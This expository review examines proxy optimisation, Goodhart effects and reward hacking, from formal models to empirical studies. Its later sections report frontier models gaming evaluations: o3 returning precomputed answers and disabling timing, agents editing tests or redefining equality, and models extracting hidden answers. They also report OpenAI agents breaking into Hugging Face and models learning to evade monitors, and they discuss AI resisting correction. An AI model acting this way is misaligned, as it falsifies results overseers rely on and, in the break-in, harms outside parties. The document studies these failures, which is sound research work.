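Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because the theorem guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough, and real floors may not be. In one of Neth's examples, a robot optimizing a proxy for happiness removes all beauty from the world, but total utility still rises from 4 to 4.25 because beauty can't fall below zero. Compactness is also too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. When Neth rescales the example's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, keeping the ranking of states the same, compactness fails even though the robot behaves exactly as before.

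Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that every feasible state that maximises true utility has some omitted attribute above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't produce the best outcome. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the square-root example, any state without $b$ has a utility of at most 10, so Actual Balance holds if we start from a utility of 12 but not if we start from 8.

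Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the omitted-attributes theorem already says that the attribute will reach its floor. But it is much easier to think about than compactness, because we only have to ask whether the objective omits something whose complete loss nothing else could make up for. Breathable air would qualify, but the variety of a video feed might not. The robot must also be able to push the attribute to its floor and keep optimising until it has done so. Neth stresses that these results are about the long run, and they give no estimate of how quickly the harm arrives.

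Neth also measures the robot's loss against two baselines. The robot ends up $14.1 - 10 = 4.1$ below the best feasible state, a gap called its regret, and 2 below the starting state. For the designers, learning the true utility function and maximising that instead would be worth sacrificing up to 4.1 in utility.

### Contracts with gaps

Economists encountered this problem long before AI researchers did. In a *principal–agent problem*, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose goals may differ. *Governing AI Agents* treats AI alignment as a principal–agent problem with the usual "agency costs", which include the harm from the difference in goals and the expense of monitoring the agent.

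An ideal contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why such contracts are routinely impossible. People can't foresee every situation, and it costs too much to write down all the ones they do. Courts also can't enforce a term if nobody can verify whether the agent met it. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for \$200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

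The same reasons apply to reward functions. Designers overlook side effects, don't have time to code for every case, and want some things that no known method can turn into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

Yet incomplete contracts seldom lead to disaster, because law and custom in effect add terms to them. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day there is a vase in its path. If its reward depends only on the boxes, it will knock the vase over. A worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around the vase, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on outside norms in a similar way.

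They don't think a general rule against disturbing things would be enough. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same patients.

A language model trained on human writing presumably knows that people value vases. Whether it acts on that knowledge depends on how closely its behaviour follows the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is connected to human utility only through the proxy, so in their model it never takes account of things the objective leaves out.

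### Strong incentives on measured work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. In their 1991 result, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe it, the best reward for a measured task accounts for the effort it draws away from the unmeasured ones, so it may be better to reward the measured task less strongly than the employer could. A school might pay teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving in favor of test preparation. Similarly, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if the reward for cooperating with other drivers is much less reliable.

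Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.
- When the agent has several tools, combining them creates new dimensions of quality.

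The first four are enough for the main result, together with an assumption about how the agent behaves. Let $w_i$ be the true value of quality $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation. The agent allocates its effort as if quality $i$ had the weight

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

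$\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's behaviour depends on the evaluation rather than on the designers' real goals. Wang and Huang assume that effort has diminishing returns and that both the agent and the ideal plan put some effort into every quality. They prove that the agent then puts less effort than the designers would want into every quality the evaluation doesn't cover.

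In the square-root example, the agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally valuable qualities and the evaluation covers only $a$, so $w_i = 1$ for both and $r_a = 1$. The agent spends effort on each quality in proportion to the square of its weight. If $\lambda = 0.5$, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the agent spends 80 units on $a$ and 20 on $b$, and true utility is 13.4. If $\lambda = 0.9$, it spends 99 units on $a$ and 1 on $b$, and utility is 10.9. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the agent becomes Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot and utility falls to 10, so even the moderate concern for the real goal at $\lambda = 0.5$ prevents most of the damage.

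A weaker reward also helps, as Holmström and Milgrom would predict. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and $r_a$ is only 0.2, the agent spends 59 units on $a$ and 41 on $b$, and utility is 14.08, almost the best possible. The model makes this look easier than it is, because the agent always spends its whole budget, while a worker with weaker incentives might do less work.

This case also contradicts Wang and Huang's corollary that the agent neglects any covered quality whose reward is below its true value. Here $r_a$ is below $w_a$, but the agent puts 59 units of effort into $a$ when the ideal is 50. Its effort depends on the relative sizes of the weights, so it can put too much into a quality with a low reward if another quality has no reward.

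They propose that designers calculate the ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ for each quality before deployment, to predict where the agent will do too much or too little. For example, raters may struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. The reward model would then give too much weight to pleasing people, and the agent would flatter them. The ratio seems useful for qualities the designers can name, but they can't calculate it for one they haven't thought of.

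### More tools and less coverage

The fifth axiom says that an agent with $T$ tools has at least

$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

dimensions of quality, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of pairs of tools that interact in a way that matters. Each tool adds the question of whether the agent uses it correctly, and each interacting pair adds the question of whether the agent combines them correctly. Wang and Huang also assume that evaluating each dimension has some minimum cost. They prove that if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the fraction of dimensions it covers tends to zero.

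Suppose every pair interacts, and the developers can afford to evaluate five dimensions per tool:

| Tools | Dimensions of quality | Dimensions evaluated | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 1% |

If only one pair in ten interacts, coverage is still 84 per cent with 100 tools but falls to 10 per cent with 1,000. The assumption about testing effort may be too pessimistic, because one test can cover several interactions. For instance, Zhao and colleagues' hidden tests for a database combined several commands in a single query.

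Wang and Huang go on to claim that reward hacking gets worse "structurally and without bound" as coverage falls. They say this follows from their main result, but that result only compares the agent with the ideal. It doesn't compare one level of coverage with another, and in their model the claim can be false. Suppose there are many equally valuable qualities, with $\lambda = 0.5$, square-root returns and a reward of 1 for each covered quality. If the evaluation covers a fraction $k$ of them, the agent achieves

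$$\frac{1+k}{\sqrt{1+3k}}$$

of the best possible value. It loses 5.7 per cent when the evaluation covers a third of the qualities, but only 0.5 per cent when it covers one in a hundred. Nearly all the qualities are then uncovered, and the agent divides most of its effort evenly among them.

The claim does hold if the developers keep the total reward constant and concentrate it on fewer qualities. The loss is 18 per cent at one-third coverage and 80 per cent at one per cent coverage. So the danger depends on both how much the evaluation misses and how strongly it rewards what it still covers. Wang and Huang suggest a useful experiment, giving the same model more tools and measuring its work on qualities outside the evaluation. They report no experiments of their own.

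Wang and Huang present two further ideas only as conjectures. The first is that above some level of capability, an agent will spend part of its resources making its work harder to evaluate. A weak agent gains more from doing the work, but as returns diminish, it may gain more by weakening the evaluation. Wang and Huang name this weakening after Campbell, and the gaming of a fixed evaluation after Goodhart. The second conjecture is that in some range above this level, a more capable agent may leave people worse off. They haven't proved that this capability threshold exists in general, and they concede that their assumptions here are plausible but not undeniable.

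### Simple proxies that leave nothing out

One way to avoid leaving things out could be to give the agent's work a single overall score that depends on many qualities. For example, an agent that maximised $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ would choose the ideal 50 of each. Wang and Huang object that a single score has only one dimension, however complex the system that produces it, so it covers even less than a list of separate scores. But although their axiom allows any kind of evaluation, their proof covers only those that ignore some qualities completely.

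Neth makes a similar point about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A proxy can simplify the true utility by leaving out attributes, but it can also depend on every attribute and have a simpler form. For example, if the true utility is a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ with unknown weights, designers might use $x + y$. The omitted-attributes theorem does not apply to this proxy, because the proxy includes both attributes.

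Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion. They suppose that training can guarantee an agent whose value function increases with every attribute that people care about. The function may still differ from human values in its tradeoffs between attributes, so they call it a *tradeoff proxy*. As in their railway example, they ask what happens as the agent's optimising power grows without limit.

The answer depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. (If the feasible set doesn't include its boundary, we add it first.) Cross and colleagues prove that if the feasible set is bounded, some tradeoff proxy drives human value to $\eta$ or below if and only if human value is that low somewhere on the frontier. A tradeoff proxy reaches its maximum only on the frontier, because anywhere else the agent could still raise one attribute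 without lowering another. And for any point on the frontier, they construct a tradeoff proxy that is highest only there.

In the square-root example, the frontier is the line $a + b = 100$, and utility on this line is lowest at the two ends, where it is 10. The proxy $a + 0.99b$ leads to one of these ends. A unit of $a$ always scores slightly more than a unit of $b$, so the agent moves the whole budget to $a$, just as it would if the proxy omitted $b$. The proxy $2\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ gives $a$ twice the weight it should have, but the agent stops at $a = 80$ and $b = 20$, with a utility of 13.4. In this example, diminishing returns in the proxy matter more than accurate weights.

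Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and measures both accurately. But some proxy for the tradeoff between them still leads it to buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who don't enjoy them.

A tradeoff proxy can even lead to the worst feasible state, but only under unusual conditions. There must be a feasible state that, compared with each other feasible state, is strictly better in at least one respect and strictly worse in at least one other. Suppose a charity has to spend exactly 100 on two programmes, with $a$ going to the first and $b$ to the second. The true value is $2a + b$, and the proxy is $a + 2b$. An agent maximising the proxy spends everything on $b$, for a true value of 100, which is the lowest possible. Spending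 everything on $a$ would have given 200. If the charity could also leave money unspent, the worst state would instead be spending nothing. Cross and colleagues accept that such cases are not very natural.

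## Evidence from trained AI systems

Engineers can check fairly directly how often carefully built proxies are wrong in software benchmarks, by reading each task alongside the tests that grade it and judging whether the two match.

### Two audited benchmarks

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a reported problem and the code from before the fix. The model writes a change without seeing the tests. The change must pass the tests that came with the original fix, as well as older tests of unrelated features. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers check each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. Developers then used this set, SWE-bench Verified, to compare their best models.

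OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4 per cent). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked features that the description didn't specify. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

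We can't apply the 59.4 per cent to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 kept failing, and a faulty test is a common reason to fail. But the 82 known cases alone are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, even though three experts had checked every task. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, since o3 would usually have passed them.

A model can pass a test that rejects good work by reproducing what the original programmer wrote from its training data. If the unaudited tasks are all sound, a model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6 per cent. The best score was already 80.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter, learned from the project's release notes, that the tests required but the task description omitted. So near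 the top of the scale, a higher score partly measured how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. This is an extremal Goodhart effect, because the score was a better guide to skill when models were weaker.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and two groups reviewed the flagged tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249, or 34.1 per cent. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

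Tests that check too little are easier to exploit, because an incomplete fix can pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks. The best pass rate among models had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the engineers are right, at most 65.9 per cent of the tasks are sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks equal to at least 14.4 per cent of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

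These benchmarks grade finished models, but developers also use unit tests as rewards in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and notes that people often assume it is robust because a program does the checking. The audits give reason to doubt that assumption. A similar rate of faults would do more damage in training than in a benchmark, because training reinforces whatever passes.

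### The rise and fall of true reward

Testing whether optimisation eventually lowers true performance requires measuring true performance many times, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they defined as the true objective. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

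The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ measures the early benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that benefit wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from about 24 million would erase the whole gain. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at $e$ times that distance.

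Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. The curve predicted the new results, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance.

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, but a quadratic in $d$ had a similar error, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

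### Selecting answers at the time of use

Best-of-n selection needs no training, so a developer can apply it to a finished model whenever someone asks a question. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which true reward has a single turning point as $n$ grows. A simple case shows why. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its proxy percentile $u$, except that the top one per cent of answers have fooled the reward model and are worth nothing. By the percentile density derived earlier, the best of $n$ answers has an average quality of

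$$\int_0^{0.99} u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}.$$

This is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.81 for the best of 10, 0.36 for the best of 100 and almost zero for the best of 1,000. As $n$ grows, the selection depends less on the range of scores where quality rises and more on the range where quality collapses. Once the collapse outweighs the rise, it does so for all larger $n$, so there is only one peak. The paper also covers the reverse pattern, which it calls reward grokking, where true reward falls before it rises. A developer who saw a small loss at $n = 4$ therefore couldn't conclude from that alone that larger values would be worse.

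How high the peak can be depends on how much data the reward model has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true reward, with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that after $M$ comparisons and with a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can beat the starting policy by more than

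$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. If every answer is relevant, 600 comparisons limit the gain to 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 comparisons to 5.2. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent.

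Researchers tested how the peak gold reward depends on $M$, the amount of data used to train the proxy, by repeating the gold-model design with newer systems. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak. A line in $\log M$ did about as well, at 99.0 per cent, while one in $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3 per cent. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the best fit. The pattern held slightly less closely when random noise had changed a third of the labels. Under this pattern, more data raises the peak reward, but each doubling adds less than the one before.

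Aouad and colleagues, like Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used no human judgments, and their largest search reached only about 8 nats. They list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

### Newer results from training

Training doesn't always produce a smooth curve. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), researchers trained Pythia language models of three sizes with a method that encourages varied answers instead of penalising distance from the starting policy, measured as KL divergence. The model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised badly at KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse in the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. Ordinary training with a well-tuned KL penalty remained stable. The KL divergence at which over-optimisation begins therefore doesn't necessarily carry over from one model to another, even within the same family.

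*Better Call Reward* (October 2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy fell. On 320 held-out questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

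Accuracy started falling early. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50 per cent after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45. There is no sign at these checkpoints of a period in which optimisation helped. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats at step 45, compared with several nats in the gold-model experiments. But training software often logs this figure per token (a word or part of a word), in which case the divergence over a whole answer would be far larger. With only 84 questions, the size of the early fall is also uncertain, and the result on 320 questions is much more reliable.

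### Exploits by frontier models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) collects cases of reward hacking from the research organisation's tests of new AI systems. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

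METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of around 30 per cent. On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, and METR thinks this may explain the difference, though the tasks may also have been harder. The rates may be underestimates, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other found.

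The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon had no concept of what its designers wanted, but that explanation doesn't fit o3. When METR asked o3 whether the graphics-processor plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most attempts.

A year later, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with such runs:

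| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheats as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and leaving them out removes much of the evidence from the longest tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went further and broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to METR, they apparently did this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

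### Capability and cheating

Wang and colleagues propose that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. They argue that a simple score gives the same reward to many behaviours, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, and that a stronger optimiser is better at finding the ones that take less effort. Some evidence fits this, but comparing models is difficult because the incentive to cheat varies from task to task.

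*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) controls for this by making honest success impossible. It alters the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description, and tells the agent to follow the description. For instance, the description asks for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Any agent that passes must have broken its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

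GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in which one test had a wrong expected value, and on 54 per cent of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On shorter problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the rate with one wrong value was 2.9 per cent. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised the test case, counted how often they had been called, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Giving agents several attempts, with feedback on the failed tests, raised both the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks, from 80 to 83 per cent, and the cheating rate on the tasks with contradictory tests, from 33 to 38 per cent.

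Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Their measure counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest.

Other experiments don't show the trend. Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Among Zhao and colleagues' coding agents, the weaker models had the larger gaps. More capable models probably tamper more, because tampering takes skill, but get fewer undeserved scores from poor code. How often a model uses the exploits available to it also seems to depend on its training and instructions, since the newer Claude models improved on the older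 one.

### Repairing the failures

Most of the recorded cases did little harm. METR called the cheating it had seen in 2025 "relatively benign (if annoying)". The programs usually failed in ways that were easy to notice, and the models openly described what they were doing. METR thought someone could construct a case where this behaviour did substantial harm, but that the case would be rather contrived. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious and makes that judgement look dated, but most recorded exploits happened inside a test and affected only a score.

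Developers can also reduce specific faults with little effort. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent by changing the prompt. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time even with the strictest prompt, but this fell to 9 per cent when it could end the task by asking for human help. The same option lowered o3's rate from 49 to 12 per cent and did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

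METR's warnings to o3 may have failed because they only prohibited cheating, whereas these prompts gave the model something else to do when it got stuck. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero for every model, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

The strongest evidence that people can repair such failures comes from the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in language models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and kept improving their score on three to five public benchmarks.

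This is optimisation against a proxy, so we might expect a Goodhart effect. Chen and colleagues took several steps to prevent one. They calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark, and the agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, so they gained little by neglecting a benchmark. A method that achieved 90 per cent on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would score 43 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under an ordinary average, and one that achieved nothing on the third would score zero. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged general ability, and kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden from the agents.

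For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the target behaviour in almost all the simulated conversations that another AI system designed to provoke it. Here, optimising for a proxy improved behaviour that the proxy didn't measure. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the variety of the benchmarks seems to have mattered.

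"Mitigate" here means reduce, and beating an untrained small model is a modest standard. The failures were also well-characterised, as the study's title indicates, and other researchers had already built benchmarks for them. Chen and colleagues contrast them with tasks where people can't reliably judge the results. Monitoring also caught the agents doing the repairs cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others built training data to imitate the benchmark.

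Those figures cover only the cheating that the monitors detected, which makes it hard to show that cheating has been fixed. METR warned in 2025 that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggested that developers instead use the monitor to find faults in the scoring function and fix those. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse behaviour. A future model with far fewer visible faults could worry METR more, because it might have learned to evade detection.

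## Whether every fixed objective must fail

Developers can often repair a proxy once they have seen it fail, as Chen and colleagues' agents did for ten known failures. A more pessimistic argument holds that repairs only delay the problem, because any objective that stays fixed while a system optimises it will end in disaster. The argument has four premises:

1. Data about people don't determine what they want unless someone adds assumptions.
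2. The assumptions we can supply leave some error in the objective.
3. Strong enough optimisation finds that error.
4. The outcomes it finds there are much worse than the present.

### The fullest version of the argument

Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David make the most complete case in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They start with what they call the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*, the common belief that training produces a model that does as well as possible on its training objective. Let $\mathcal L$ be the loss that training tries to reduce, $f^*$ the best possible model and $\hat f$ the model that training produces. The shortfall has three parts:

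$$\mathcal L(\hat f) - \mathcal L(f^*) = \text{optimisation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}.$$

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent every function. Estimation error arises because developers have only a sample of the situations in which the model will be used. For example, a model trained to recognise insects in nature photographs may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when the background changes. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it finds the best network. None of the three can be negative, and in practice none is zero, so the assumption is almost certainly false.

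A model with no shortfall would still be pursuing a proxy, because human preferences are too vague and context-dependent to write down in full. Maier and colleagues then turn to the work on error tails by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, and argue that the error can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained, which makes a strong Goodhart effect a plausible default. Nobody can measure the tail of the error without knowing the true objective, so nobody can say in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm.

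Finally, they expect capable agents to resist correction because of *convergent instrumental goals*, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, which help with almost any other goal. They therefore think developers who pass the breaking point can't go back, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of the model.

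Several of these steps are weaker than they look. An error that is never zero may still be harmless. If a proxy is within 0.01 of the true objective everywhere, maximising it loses at most 0.02, because the proxy can overrate the chosen outcome by at most 0.01 and underrate the best one by at most 0.01. Having many dimensions doesn't make an error heavy-tailed either. A sum of many small, independent errors rarely gets very large, just as a thousand fair coin tosses will give 600 or more heads less than once in a billion attempts. A heavy tail requires errors that occur together or a single error with no effective limit. Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can measure the tail, but that is also a reason to be unsure whether it is heavy.

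Their claim about the breaking point is better supported. Over-optimisation didn't set in at the same KL divergence even across the three sizes of Pythia model. But developers don't always need to locate the point in advance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it by measuring the gold score as they optimised, and a developer who sees true performance fall can go back to an earlier version. The claim is alarming only if the harm is hidden or irreversible, so the alarm depends on the prediction that agents will resist correction. The claim is also a problem for the proposed limit, because a developer who can't estimate the breaking point can't tell how early to stop.

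The conclusion can't apply to every fixed objective. A chess program has a fixed objective and plays far better than any person, but it can only choose moves, so it can't damage anything the objective leaves out. Maier and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-purpose AI. In one of their examples, researchers told o3 and DeepSeek-R1 to beat a chess engine. The models had the same objective as a chess program but many more ways to pursue it, and they often exploited flaws in the software running the game once they had inferred that they couldn't win by legal play.

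### Ignorance predicts an average result

The first premise doesn't imply a disaster. As the three-point example showed, if we know nothing about how a system's objective relates to ours, we should expect an average outcome by our standards, however long the system searches. That is a disaster only if average outcomes are much worse than the present. Marklund and colleagues assume they are when they compare the primordial value with the contemporary value.

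Adding the next two premises doesn't change this. They imply that optimisation will find an outcome the proxy overrates, but an overrated outcome can still be good. Suppose the present is worth 0.6 and a system would achieve 0.9 if it never found a serious flaw in its objective. With probability $p$ it finds one and produces an outcome worth $v$ instead. On average, the system improves on the present if

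$$p < \frac{0.3}{0.9 - v}.$$

If $v = 0.5$, the system is worth running even with a 74 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If $v = 0$, the chance must be below 33 per cent, and if $v = -100$, below 0.3 per cent. If $v$ is 0.6 or more, no flaw can make things worse than they are now. So the fourth premise determines how much error we can tolerate, and the case for disaster depends mostly on it.

### Whether language models already know what people want

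In an essay on the hidden complexity of wishes, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a building in danger. If you ask only for distance from the building, the genie may throw her out, since your wish didn't mention her health or the many other things you care about. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that language models have made this kind of failure much less of a worry. GPT-4 usually did what people meant, even when their words allowed another reading.

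Barnett agrees that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, never doubted that an advanced AI could understand human values. But he says they also expected difficulty with *value identification*, or specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones well enough for a machine to optimise it safely. We can ask a language model to judge an outcome, and Barnett thinks its judgement is approaching that of an average person. He claims only that GPT-4 provides much of the function that seemed so hard to write, not that it cares about human values.

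Yudkowsky replied that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the system itself prefers, and that complex values make this harder because there is more to get right. Barnett accepted another commenter's summary of his position, that a very short program can now point to roughly human values by asking GPT what is good. A critic objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered. Others replied that a stranger would be slow and lack context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

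The phone example shows that a short pointer is no use if it points to a poor judge. But a judge can be good at answering questions and still give ratings that are unsafe to maximise. Suppose a model rates a large set of plans, and rates 99.9 per cent of them correctly. Half the plans are acceptable, and one in 100,000 is excellent. The model's mistakes, one plan in 1,000, all give the top rating to a bad plan. If we pick at random from the plans it rates acceptable or better, we get a bad one about 0.2 per cent of the time. If we pick from those with the top rating, we get a bad one 99 per cent of the time, because the bad plans there outnumber the excellent ones by a hundred to one.

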